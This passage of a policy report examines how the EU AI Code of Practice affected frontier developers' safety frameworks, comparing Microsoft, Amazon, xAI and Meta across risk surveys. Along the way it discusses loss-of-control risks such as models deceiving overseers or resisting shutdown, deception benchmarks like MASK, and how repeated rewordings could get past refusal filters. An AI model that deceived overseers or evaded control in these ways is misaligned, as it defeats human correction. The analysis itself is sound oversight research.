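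SaferAI's scoring of frameworks, discussed below, uses the broadest rule, under which a company can satisfy the loss of control item by covering autonomous AI research. This is reasonable for a general comparison but less suitable for judging the Code's effect, because a threshold for automated research leaves out much of the Code's definition of loss of control.

The choice of rule also determines how much the Code could have changed a developer's framework. Under SaferAI's rule, Amazon covered three of the four risks before it signed and had to add only one domain. Under the strictest rule, it covered two and had to add two. If Amazon added tests for deception or resistance to shutdown to its existing research domain, a survey using SaferAI's broader rule would miss the change, even though it is the sort of change the Code calls for.

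CBRN risks raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Meta and OpenAI set thresholds for chemical and biological risks but not for radiological or nuclear ones, so all seven companies covered at least part of the category, but only five covered all of it. Most surveys count full and partial coverage together, which hides a gap that the Code would require a signatory to close.

### METR's second count

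METR updated its survey in December 2025, five months after the Code came out. The update covered the same twelve companies as the earlier version, so the two versions give the cleanest before-and-after comparison available.

Nine of the twelve entries list the same domains in both editions, including those for Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Meta. Anthropic's entry gained cyber operations. OpenAI's lost persuasion, and its "model autonomy" domain was narrowed to "AI self-improvement". Google DeepMind's gained harmful manipulation, and "misalignment" replaced "deceptive alignment". The Anthropic and OpenAI revisions came before the final Code, while Google DeepMind's came after it, in the version of its framework announced in September 2025.

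Two frameworks listed manipulation in March and two in December. NVIDIA's listed it both times, OpenAI's only in March, and Google DeepMind's only in December. Of the twelve developers, seven had signed at least the Code's safety chapter, and one of those seven listed manipulation in each edition. NVIDIA was the only one of the five non-signatories to list it, so neither group's count changed. NVIDIA's framework also covered unlawful discrimination at scale, which the Code's drafters had removed from their mandatory list.

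The unchanged count is good evidence against a rapid effect on public frameworks but weak evidence against a slow one. METR notes that its December edition refers to "some" developers' updated frameworks, so that edition may have missed a revision. Five months is also a short time for a company to build new tests and thresholds, especially when the AI Office had promised signatories leniency until August 2026.

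Other parts of the frameworks changed a little more. METR found provisions on accountability in ten frameworks in March and in all twelve in December. It found conditions for halting deployment in eight in March and nine in December. The number with capability thresholds stayed at nine, although a signatory would need them to apply the Code's rule on measurable risk tiers.

### The growth in frameworks and the additions of 2025

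The November 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. The Code's publication did not prompt this increase, because METR had already counted twelve by March, at least three months before the Code was final. The increase coincided with the Paris summit deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul.

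The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, more directly addresses which risks the frameworks cover. According to the report, several developers updated their frameworks in 2025 and added sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment, and autonomous replication and adaptation. This is limited evidence of a broad move towards the Code's list, because the report groups the three additions in one sentence and cites only two documents for them. One is OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which predates the final Code and dropped persuasion.

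The report's table of twelve frameworks shows limited change, listing manipulation only for Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and G42. G42 is the one addition to METR's December list, and it results from a different reading of G42's document. The table also describes Anthropic's cyber domain as still "under assessment", a qualification that METR's shorter entry omits.

| Survey | Frameworks compared | Frameworks listing manipulation |
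| --- | --- | --- |
| METR, March 2025 | 12 | 2: OpenAI, NVIDIA |
| METR, December 2025 | 12 | 2: Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, February 2026 | 12 | 3: Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, G42 |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 5 | 2: Google DeepMind, Anthropic |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarizes the additions to developers' frameworks, but says it is too early to assess in detail how the EU's rules, California's SB 53 and similar requirements will affect companies' practices. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, also co-chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, so he had some reason to credit the Code with an effect if the evidence had shown one.

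### SaferAI's scores

The surveys described so far record whether a framework mentions a risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, tried to measure how well it deals with that risk. The team, from SaferAI, scored the same twelve companies from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher initially scored most of the criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed the results for consistency. The frameworks they read included Google DeepMind's September 2025 version and xAI's final version of August 2025.

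Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On risk identification, the part closest to the Code's list, the median was 16%. Nine of the twelve companies each monitored two to four risk domains. Only Google DeepMind covered all four domains that SaferAI expected. These match the Code's domains, apart from the broad treatment of loss of control.

Stelling and colleagues also checked whether companies explained why they left risks out, and most did not. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI scored 0% on this criterion. OpenAI and Meta published general tests for including a risk, such as whether the harm would be plausible, severe, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, but they didn't say which test each excluded risk had failed. Manipulation could plausibly fail the last test, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back. Under the Code,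 a signatory with a covered model can't exclude manipulation for that reason.

Cohere was unusually open about leaving out radiological and nuclear risks, autonomy and self-replication. It considered the research on them too immature. Cohere has since signed the Code, so if it ever builds a model with systemic risk, it will have to assess CBRN and loss-of-control risks despite those doubts.

The scores are a poor measure of coverage. Meta scored 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, although Google DeepMind covered all four domains and Meta covered neither loss of control nor manipulation. Meta earned its points through explicit threat scenarios and monitoring commitments. Even on the narrower criterion of covering risks known from research, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored 75%, although OpenAI had no manipulation domain. The criterion gave extra credit for dividing loss of control into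 more specific risks, which OpenAI does. Stelling and colleagues describe these subdivisions as "tracked", whereas the Future of Life Institute lists long-range autonomy among OpenAI's research categories.

The study is most useful for showing that a framework can list a risk domain but include little detail on it. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Companies tended to describe research they hoped to do, without naming safeguards they would apply. xAI's framework is another example. Stelling and colleagues note that the final version dropped the specific capability thresholds in the draft, yet METR's December edition still counts xAI among the nine frameworks with thresholds. Google DeepMind's framework became both broader and vaguer in September 2025. It added manipulation, but replaced a threshold for AI research that referred to doubling the 2020–2024 rate of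 progress with one that referred only to "historical rates".

No company scored above 10% on looking for risks that nobody had identified in advance. This evidence suggests that developers had hardly begun to include anything like the Code's open search for such risks in their frameworks.

SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, which came third, so it had an interest in some of these results. The team assessed only what the frameworks commit companies to, so a company that tests thoroughly in private but publishes few commitments would score badly. This kind of survey can't show whether a company that lists manipulation as a risk ever tests a model for it.

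### The position in mid-2026

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index appears to be the latest broad comparison. It uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission gained the power to fine providers. The institute collected public documents and survey answers on nine companies, and a panel of seven outside experts graded the companies. For safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, but the panel decided the grades. The index is the most directly relevant of the surveys because it also compares each company's list of risks with the Code's Measure 2.1.

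Five of the nine companies had public frameworks. Google DeepMind's covered CBRN, cyber offence, manipulation, and a combined area of AI research and misalignment. Meta had added loss of control in an April 2026 revision and was looking into radiological and nuclear risks, but still had no manipulation domain. OpenAI's framework (the April 2025 version) and xAI's (the August 2025 version) did not list manipulation either.

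Anthropic's entry depends on which of its documents is assessed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for CBRN weapons, sabotage by a model and automated research, but left out cyber offence and manipulation. A separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covered all four of the Code's risks by March 2026, and the institute marks manipulation there as new. Stelling and colleagues knew of an earlier version of that framework, from December 2025, but assessed the Responsible Scaling Policy because they considered it more comprehensive. A survey limited to each company's best-known framework could therefore report that Anthropic ignores manipulation, even though another of its public documents has thresholds for it.

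Counting both of Anthropic's documents, two of the five companies covered all four risks by June 2026, compared with none in early July 2025. Meta also began covering loss of control. These changes were larger than any in METR's December count. But Meta was among the companies that widened their frameworks even though it refused to sign the Code, and OpenAI signed without changing its public framework. The institute links the fuller frameworks to approaching compliance deadlines in both the United States and the EU, so it is unclear how much each set of deadlines contributed.

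The panel's grades don't correspond any more closely to which companies signed the Code. For safety frameworks, it gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Mistral AI, which signed the whole Code, received an F because it had no public framework. The AI Office may still hold an unpublished framework from Mistral if the company has a model with systemic risk.

The index leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the whole Code, so it can't show how they compare with Meta in 2026. The last survey to include all three was the international report of February 2026, whose table lists the same domains for Microsoft and Amazon that METR had recorded eleven months earlier.

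## Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the whole Code

In February 2025 Microsoft and Amazon each published a safety framework covering CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and some form of AI autonomy. Neither framework had a domain for manipulation or loss of control. Both companies later signed every chapter of the Code. In February 2026 Microsoft added the two missing risks and named the Code among its reasons, although it has published no thresholds for either. Amazon does not appear to have changed its public framework.

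### How Microsoft's framework worked in 2025

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covered three capabilities: help with CBRN weapons, help with highly disruptive cyber-attacks, and "advanced autonomy", meaning the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, including AI research. The same three appear in Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which the company filed that April under a voluntary international reporting scheme. The third draft of the Code, published a month earlier, included loss of control and manipulation in its mandatory list, so Microsoft does not seem to have adjusted its own list in anticipation of the final Code.

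Under the framework, Microsoft tests models in two stages. It first screens a model with benchmarks of general ability, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. If the model shows frontier-level performance, testers examine each tracked capability directly. They try to bring out everything the model can do, for example by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools, and rate it low, medium, high or critical on each capability.

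Microsoft may release a model rated low or medium with its ordinary safeguards. A high or critical rating requires further review and extra safeguards, and Microsoft may release the model only after a new assessment rates it medium or below. If it can't lower the rating that far, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment.

The ratings come from a table for each capability. For CBRN weapons, a model rates low if it offers only public information, and medium if it gives someone with a relevant PhD some help developing a known threat. It rates high if it gives that expert meaningful help with a novel threat, or gives a person with a general science education meaningful help with a known one. It rates critical if the novel threat it helps the expert develop would be highly dangerous, or if it makes a known weapon much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and use.

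These levels are more detailed than a single red line, but they're hard to measure. Microsoft does not say how much help counts as "meaningful", and it defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is at an early stage. The autonomy table is more concrete because it rates a model by how long its tasks would take a person. Tasks of less than an hour put a model at low, a few hours at medium, and several days at high. A model that could fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour would be rated critical.

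### What changed in February 2026

The change log in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2026 describes a "one year update following finalization of the EU Code of Practice", New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53. The first change it lists is "adding harmful manipulation and loss of control as tracked high-risk capabilities".

This is much better evidence of motive than the timing alone. "Following" could mean only that the update came later, but the log also lists changes made to align with regulation, so the reference to the Code probably does more than date the update. A bigger limitation is that the entry names three texts together without showing which of them prompted which addition.

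The new definitions are more specific evidence of the Code's influence. Microsoft defines loss of control as a model undermining human control so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. The Code uses the same three verbs in the same order. Microsoft defines harmful manipulation as the ability to "strategically distort" behaviour or beliefs at scale, and the Code refers to "strategic distortion". Microsoft could have arrived at similar concepts independently, but it probably would not have matched the Code's wording in both definitions by chance.

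Microsoft didn't copy everything from the Code. Its definition of manipulation mentions only manipulation at scale and omits the Code's reference to high-stakes decision-makers. Its CBRN definition still concerns people who want to develop and deploy a weapon, whereas the Code's also covers accidents. A survey would list Microsoft as covering both risks without showing either difference.

The revision changed more than the list of capabilities:

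| Feature | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracked capabilities | CBRN, offensive cyber, advanced autonomy | The same three, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Capabilities with threshold tables | All three | The original three only |
| Models that Microsoft screens | Those it expects to have frontier capabilities, and any pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those covered by frontier AI laws, and substantially fine-tuned models |
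| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | When a deployed model's risk profile changes materially |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |

The update that brought Microsoft's list of risks into line with the Code also weakened parts of its framework. Microsoft had promised to discuss possible improvements every six months and now promises to do so at least once a year, the Code's minimum. In its change log, Microsoft attributes the new interval to "regulatory obligations" and the less frequent deep assessments to emerging industry standards.

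Microsoft's new screening rule should cover models trained with less compute, because the AI Act's threshold is a tenth of Microsoft's old compute trigger. But Microsoft also dropped its 2025 requirement to screen a model it expected to move beyond the existing frontier, even one trained with little compute. The 2026 text requires screening such a model only if a law covers it or the fine-tuning rule applies.

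Under a new rule on fine-tuning, Microsoft will screen a model it adapts, including another company's, if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. When Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 floating-point operations, so the framework includes the European threshold explicitly.

Other additions resemble the Code's procedures. Microsoft now describes how it looks for new risks, through open-ended red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), literature reviews, incident monitoring and conversations with outside experts. It also says it builds a risk model for each tracked capability, setting out who might cause harm, in what scenario, and which technical obstacles a model would have to remove. Its reason for leaving other risks off the list is brief and general: they don't threaten national security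 or public safety on a large scale. That is still an improvement on 2025, when SaferAI gave Microsoft 0% for explaining its exclusions.

### Two risks without thresholds

Microsoft provides no tables for the two new capabilities. Instead, it says of each, in almost identical words, that it is researching how to evaluate models before deployment and how to set "appropriate risk acceptance criteria".

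This leaves a gap in the process. Suppose Microsoft trains a model that is very good at deceiving the people who oversee it. The first-stage benchmarks measure general abilities, so they might flag the model as advanced without revealing anything about deception. Testers would then move to the deeper assessment, which uses thresholds in the appendix to rate the model on each tracked capability. The appendix has no thresholds for loss of control, so testers would have no basis for giving the high or critical rating that triggers the framework's extra safeguards and its commitment to pause.

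No level in the autonomy table refers to deception or to evading control, so a deceptive model would go to further review only if it could also complete several days of work alone. The 2025 version mentioned automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before answering), which is one way to notice deception, but the 2026 version no longer does.

For manipulation, Microsoft cites its code of conduct, which bans customers from using its AI services to intentionally manipulate people. The ban may deter some misuse and gives Microsoft grounds to cut off customers who break it, but it does not measure how persuasive a model is.

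Microsoft's public text therefore lacks the measurable tiers that Measure 4.1 requires for these two risks. It also lacks the estimates the Code requires of when future models will reach higher tiers. The version sent to the AI Office could contain more, but it would be strange if Microsoft had already finished its acceptance criteria in February 2026 while telling the public that it was still researching them.

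Listing a risk is arguably useful even before anyone can measure it. Because Microsoft lists manipulation, its own rules commit the company to working out who might use a model to manipulate people, and how. Red teams can use those scenarios before Microsoft sets a threshold. Outsiders also have something specific to ask about at the next annual review, which they wouldn't have if Microsoft had left manipulation off the list until its methods were ready.

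A premature threshold could do harm. If Microsoft had chosen a cut-off on a short persuasion test that turned out to predict little about real campaigns, models could have received a "low" rating that meant almost nothing, and people inside the company might then have stopped investigating the risk. Saying that the research is still under way is at least accurate.

This argument would be more convincing if Microsoft had committed to a date, or if it had not already agreed to set tiers. Other developers have also gone further. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework had thresholds for manipulation by March 2026. They may be poor, but they show that a company can publish thresholds for others to criticise. Microsoft's best remaining defence is that the AI Office had promised signatories leniency until August 2026, and that a company without a covered model does not urgently need a complete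 set of tiers.

Microsoft doesn't seem to have filled the gap since. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), which describes an August 2026 product release, still links to the February framework. The next annual review is due by February 2027.

### Microsoft's own account of the update and the Code

Microsoft presented the February update as modest in its transparency report. It wrote that it had aligned the framework with emerging regulatory requirements and responded to internal and external feedback, and that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy".

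That phrase has two plausible meanings. Microsoft may already have been examining models for loss of control and manipulation, and disclosed it only in 2026. In that case the Code made an existing practice visible, which helps outsiders but doesn't directly make any model safer. Or Microsoft may have added the two headings without changing what its staff did. The report describes the revision as giving "greater transparency" about how the company evaluates risks, which supports the first meaning. But Microsoft admits in the framework that evaluation methods are still under research, which makes it hard to believe that the earlier practice was extensive.

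Microsoft also gives a technical reason for part of the change. It says the growing abilities of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) can increase the risk of people losing effective control, and it lists the framework update among its responses. So Microsoft might have added loss of control even without the Code, because its products were becoming more autonomous. The regulatory explanation is stronger for manipulation, which Microsoft doesn't mention in that passage.

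Microsoft does some of its work on control outside the framework. The company says it has built tools that give each agent an identity, limit what it can access, require human approval for sensitive actions and let administrators shut it off. These are practical controls over products, but they don't show whether a new model would try to get around them, which a loss-of-control evaluation would need to establish.

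Microsoft has emphasised customers more than catastrophic risk in its public remarks on the Code. In its transparency report, it presents adherence as a way of "providing clarity and confidence for customers" and says it was among the first providers to release a general-purpose model in the EU under the Code. The model was MAI-Image-1, an image generator, and Microsoft offered a summary of its training data and a model card as evidence. Those documents concern transparency and have little to do with the four systemic risks. The model's reviewers concentrated on violence, nudity and child safety.

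The same report includes concerns that overly broad or prescriptive regulation could slow innovation and that gaps in regulation could undermine trust. These concerns fit a company that sells AI services to banks, hospitals and governments. Such customers often need documents for their own compliance, so Microsoft had a commercial reason to sign the Code, whatever it thought of the risk list.

### A Microsoft model released after the update

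Microsoft gets many of the models in its products from other companies, but it also builds its own. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) announced a reasoning model on 2 June 2026, and a wider public preview followed in August. The release came four months after the framework update, so it may show whether the longer list affected testing.

According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), internal red teams tested the model in fifteen rounds, using more than 2,170 adversarial scenarios of five to ten conversational turns each. In the categories Microsoft prioritised for repair, the overall success rate of attacks was roughly 22% lower for the final candidate than for the unmitigated model. Microsoft's central red team and outside vendors separately examined automated attacks, misuse for hacking, mental-health harms and weaknesses in other languages.

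None of this tested the five capabilities in the way the framework describes. According to the technical report, structured dangerous-capability and uplift evaluations were out of scope for the release. Microsoft's benchmark included prompts on CBRN and elections, but it measured whether the model refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. A model that refuses a plain request for propaganda can still be highly persuasive once someone gets around the refusal.

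The omission probably didn't break the Code, because the model appears to fall below the AI Act's threshold. MAI-Thinking-1 has about 962 billion parameters, but it uses only 34.7 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Microsoft trained the base model on 33.55 trillion tokens. Applying the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^24 operations

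That is about 70% of the 10^25 threshold. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model learns from feedback on its answers. This stage would have had to add more than 40% to the total for the model to exceed the threshold. Microsoft ran it for thousands of steps, so it could have added that much, but nothing in the report suggests that it did.

The old framework probably wouldn't have required screening either. It covered models expected to go beyond the existing frontier, and Microsoft describes this model as strong for its size. In Microsoft's blind comparisons, human raters preferred the model to Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 49% to 45%, but preferred the larger Claude Opus 4.6 by 52% to 43%.

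MAI-Thinking-1 is therefore weak evidence of whether Microsoft would follow its longer list when required to. If the company has no other model above the threshold, it revised the list before the Code's duties applied to any of its models. That would make the February update more impressive as a voluntary step, but also easier, since no release depended on the missing thresholds.

### Amazon's three thresholds

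Amazon set one "critical capability threshold" in each of the three domains of its Frontier Model Safety Framework:

- **CBRN weapons:** the model could guide a non-expert well enough to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon, beyond what existing tools and public research allow.
- **Offensive cyber operations:** the model could help someone with undergraduate-level knowledge to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
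- **Automated AI research:** the model could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

Amazon tests a model's full capabilities before release. If the model reaches a threshold, staff add safeguards and test again, and senior leaders decide whether to release it. Amazon promises not to deploy a model whose safeguards prove inadequate but, unlike Microsoft, doesn't promise to pause development.

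Surveys sometimes credit Amazon with partial coverage of loss of control because of the third domain. This is generous, because Amazon says it worries that automated research could speed up the creation of models with greater CBRN, cyber or other severe risks, and it introduces all its thresholds as capabilities that could harm the public "if misused". A model that resisted shutdown without anyone misusing it would fit poorly in this framework.

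The Code requires at least one tier above anything a company's models have reached, so a single threshold per domain isn't necessarily a breach. Amazon's three thresholds could meet this requirement for CBRN and cyber offence as long as its models stay below them. Loss of control and manipulation are larger problems for its compliance.

Amazon said it would revisit the framework at least annually and update it "as necessary". The first anniversary passed in February 2026, but Amazon does not seem to have published a revised version or a separate European compliance document like Anthropic's. It could have kept its promise by reviewing the text and deciding that nothing needed to change. In that case, it would have concluded that signing the Code did not call for a new public list of risks.

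Amazon's other statements from the months after signing list the same three domains. Its *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published on 31 October, describes a "particular focus on three critical risk domains" and lists CBRN, offensive cyber and automated AI research. The reporting form includes a question about how companies work with others on systemic risks in particular, and Amazon's answer mentions universities, industry partners, government agencies and independent evaluators, but not the Code. Its answer about technical standards and best practices for assessing risks names several standards bodies but also omits the Code. Both answers were obvious places to mention the Code, since Amazon had recently accepted its detailed method for assessing systemic risks.

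### What Amazon tested before and after signing

Amazon has published evaluations of two models under its framework, one from the month the Code came out and one from after Amazon signed it. The evaluations allow a more direct comparison than the framework does because they show which risks Amazon's staff chose to report on.

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) assesses what was then Amazon's most capable multimodal model, which could process text, images and video, in the framework's three domains. Amazon says the work combined automated benchmarks with expert red teaming and "multi-agent stress tests". Amazon also brought in Nemesys Insights, a specialist firm, for CBRN, and METR for automated AI research. METR had already given feedback on the framework while Amazon was developing it.

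Signatories to the Code commit to using independent evaluators in most cases. Amazon was already using them in two of its three domains before that commitment applied.

The later evaluation is more informative about the Code's influence. Amazon released Nova 2 Lite on 2 December 2025, four months after the AI Act's duties began to apply, so the company couldn't use the extra time the Act gives older models. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026) describes the model as one of the most capable reasoning models in its series. It can take in up to a million tokens at once, enough for a large codebase or a long video.

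Amazon's published evaluation again covered CBRN, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research, using benchmarks and expert red teaming. It had no domain for manipulation and no separate one for loss of control, so signing the Code had not changed which risks it covered.

Amazon may still have run the other tests. The evaluation's stated purpose was to apply Amazon's framework, so the team had no particular reason to include work done for another document. If Nova 2 Lite is a model with systemic risk, Amazon had to give the AI Office a confidential model report that addressed all four risks. But if that report contained serious work on manipulation, Amazon could easily have told the public about it but didn't.

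### Why Amazon's public list may not have changed

Simple disregard for the Code is a possible explanation, but it has the least support. Amazon continued to publish risk evaluations after signing, and it has produced at least some of the documents that the AI Act requires. *Nova 2 Lite* (2026), a review by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), found a public summary of the model's training data that Amazon had last updated on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission gained its power to impose fines. The review gave the summary 88% for transparency. Amazon was evidently paying attention to the Act's documentation requirements, although the duty to publish this summary applies to general-purpose models of every size and is unrelated to the four risks.

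In early 2026, delay was a good explanation for why Amazon had not added the two headings, because developing a manipulation evaluation takes time and the AI Office's promise of leniency still applied. That explanation has become less convincing since August. By December 2026 the Code had been public for seventeen months, and Microsoft had added the headings within seven. Amazon could have done the same while continuing its research.

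A private framework is more plausible, because the Code requires signatories to publish so little. Amazon could have written a European version that covers all four risks and left its 2025 document online for everyone else. Its public evaluations still follow the 2025 document, but in that case they would be weak evidence of what regulators receive.

California's SB 53 somewhat weakens this explanation. According to the National Law Review, it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and update it within 30 days of a material change. If Amazon is such a developer and now manages its models under a substantially different framework, some of the difference should be visible in the public version. But the Californian document is about catastrophic risk, so Amazon might reasonably leave out a section on manipulation written for European regulators. Secrecy could therefore explain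 the absence of a manipulation domain more easily than the absence of an entirely new system of risk management.

Amazon may also have concluded that none of its current models has systemic risk. "Lite" suggests a smaller model, and a company can sign the safety chapter before it has a model that the chapter covers. However, Amazon advertises the Nova 2 family as extending to "frontier-level intelligence". Although that is marketing language rather than a measure of training compute, it would fit poorly with an argument that the whole family falls outside rules for the most advanced models.

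The most likely of these explanations are that Amazon has a private framework and that it has no model covered by the Code, and they could both be partly true. Either would mean that Amazon has not broken the Code. Neither fully explains why Microsoft changed its public list, since it had the same right to keep its additions private and its main new language model of 2026 was probably below the threshold too.

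## xAI, which signed one chapter, and Meta, which refused

xAI and Meta both widened the lists of risks in their safety frameworks in the first half of 2026. xAI added harmful manipulation and credited the Code in a footnote. Meta added loss of control without mentioning the Code, and it still has no manipulation domain.

### What xAI accepted

xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the safety chapter, two days before the AI Act's duties began to apply. In the statement, which appears in Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), the company said that it supports AI safety. The rest was less friendly. According to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site, xAI called other parts of the Act and the Code profoundly detrimental to innovation and considered the copyright provisions a clear overreach.

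Neither complaint was about the four specified risks, all of which xAI accepted by signing the chapter. xAI gave up only the Code's ready-made way of meeting its other duties. A full signatory can record details of its model on the Code's standard documentation form and follow the Code's copyright measures, but xAI has to show the AI Office that its own documents and copyright policy are good enough.

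Signing the safety chapter also required fairly little new work from xAI. Its draft framework already named loss of control, which most developers' frameworks did not, so manipulation was the only one of the four risks without a heading.

Elon Musk announced on 2 February 2026 that his rocket company SpaceX had acquired xAI, as reported in Berg's *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* (2026). In its May filing for a share offering, SpaceX described xAI as a subsidiary and listed the AI Act among xAI's regulatory risks, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). The European Commission still named xAI as the signatory in September 2026, and xAI LLC issued the company's latest framework. The signature therefore seems to have stayed with xAI, and SpaceX has not signed in its own name.

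### How xAI's list of risks changed

xAI published a first draft of its framework on 10 February 2025, at the time of the Paris summit. xAI's draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025) covered "two major categories of AI risk—malicious use and loss of control". This was five months before the final Code, so the Code can't be the reason that either category is there. xAI could have taken loss of control from the Code's early drafts, but those drafts also listed manipulation, which xAI left out.

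The draft applied only to models that xAI had not yet started to develop. The company promised an updated version within three months and repeated the promise in a copy dated 20 February. The update, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), came out six months later, on 20 August, three weeks after the company announced that it would sign the safety chapter. It covered the same two categories.

xAI explained "malicious use" in terms of weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, large-scale violence and attacks on critical infrastructure. The category could in principle include propaganda, but that is not enough to count it as covering manipulation.

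Signing did not quickly change xAI's list of risks. xAI wrote its next revision, renamed the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) and dated 30 December, to comply with California's SB 53. xAI quoted that law's definition of catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. These overlap with three of the Code's four risks. xAI did not add the fourth, manipulation, although it had accepted the safety chapter five months earlier.

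By April 2026, xAI was at least assessing the risk of harmful manipulation. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists this risk among the assessments carried out "in accordance with" a framework that did not yet name it.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026, finally lists four "primary risk domains": CBRN, offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In one footnote xAI attributes its terminology for manipulation to the Code's safety chapter. In another it says that the analysis behind the four domains followed that chapter. It also defines loss of control in the Code's own words.

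This attribution is clearer than Microsoft's because xAI credits only the Code for its four domains, while Microsoft named the Code alongside two American laws. California's law is also unlikely to explain the manipulation domain, since its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation. The Code changed less in the other three domains, which xAI already covered and now describes in European terms.

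The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, which covers evidence up to 3 June, recorded no manipulation domain for xAI. If xAI's June framework is included, three of the five companies with public frameworks cover all four risks, up from two.

xAI took eleven months to add the domain, which is hard to put down to the difficulty of drafting. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template on METR's website based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, already named the same four risk categories in August 2025. xAI could have adopted the headings within weeks. Its new version took effect about a month before the Commission gained the power to impose fines, so the approach of enforcement may have mattered as much as the signature.

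### What the new version contains

xAI's framework covers manipulation in little detail. It has separate passages on how xAI addresses CBRN risks, loss of control and cyber-attacks, but none on manipulation. It also contains no scenario, test or safeguard specific to manipulation, although xAI described its evaluation of the risk in the Grok 4.20 system card. The framework defines the risk more narrowly than the Code does, covering only the misuse of models with strong manipulative abilities and not models that manipulate people without being asked to.

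xAI's general procedure is much closer to the Code. For each risk, xAI says it gathers background information, runs evaluations, models how the harm could occur, estimates its probability and severity, and monitors the model after release. It promises to do a full assessment at least once a year and to apply a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If xAI follows this procedure for manipulation, its assessment should be more substantial than the published text, but outsiders can't tell from the framework whether xAI does so.

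xAI also changed its approach to cyber offence, but this seems to be a response to more capable models rather than to the Code. In December 2025, xAI reported that independent testers had found its models less able than a human professional to carry out attacks that chain many exploits, so it relied on its basic policy of refusing clearly criminal requests. Six months later, it said frontier models could already give meaningful help with cyber-attacks when run as agents. It now treats cyber offence as a core risk and describes dedicated testing, training and monitoring.

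xAI's view of loss of control has hardly moved. The 2026 framework repeats a passage from December in which the company calls exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". It still concentrates on measuring tendencies such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

### Two thresholds, now gone

In its December 2025 framework, xAI set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. Few developers had published anything so easy to check, but neither number measured how dangerous a model was.

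The first concerned biological and chemical weapons. xAI worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to build an internal set of harmless and restricted questions. xAI could release a model if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions.

This test measures how often a model and its filters let a restricted question through. It doesn't measure how much the answer would help someone build a weapon, so a highly knowledgeable model with good filters would pass, while a weak model that gave useless answers would fail. If thieves copied the first model's weights and ran it without the filters, the test result wouldn't show how much the model could help them.

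A low answer rate can also give a false sense of security when people are free to try again. Suppose every rewording of a question had an independent 5% chance of getting through. The chance of at least one answer in 20 attempts would be:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model may refuse every version of one question and answer every version of another. The true figure could therefore be much lower or higher. xAI said it continually tested its models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, but it set no numerical limit for those tests.

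The threshold also left out the rest of CBRN. xAI judged radiological and nuclear risks acceptable because it was reasonably confident that its models had not been trained on secret nuclear information, and because governments tightly control the materials. This argument is reasonable for today's models, but it includes no capability level at which xAI would reconsider. Cyber offence had no numerical threshold either.

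The second condition was for loss of control. Before releasing a model, xAI required its dishonesty rate to be below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. For instance, a model might correctly say that a product is unsafe, then deny it when told to act as the manufacturer's press officer.

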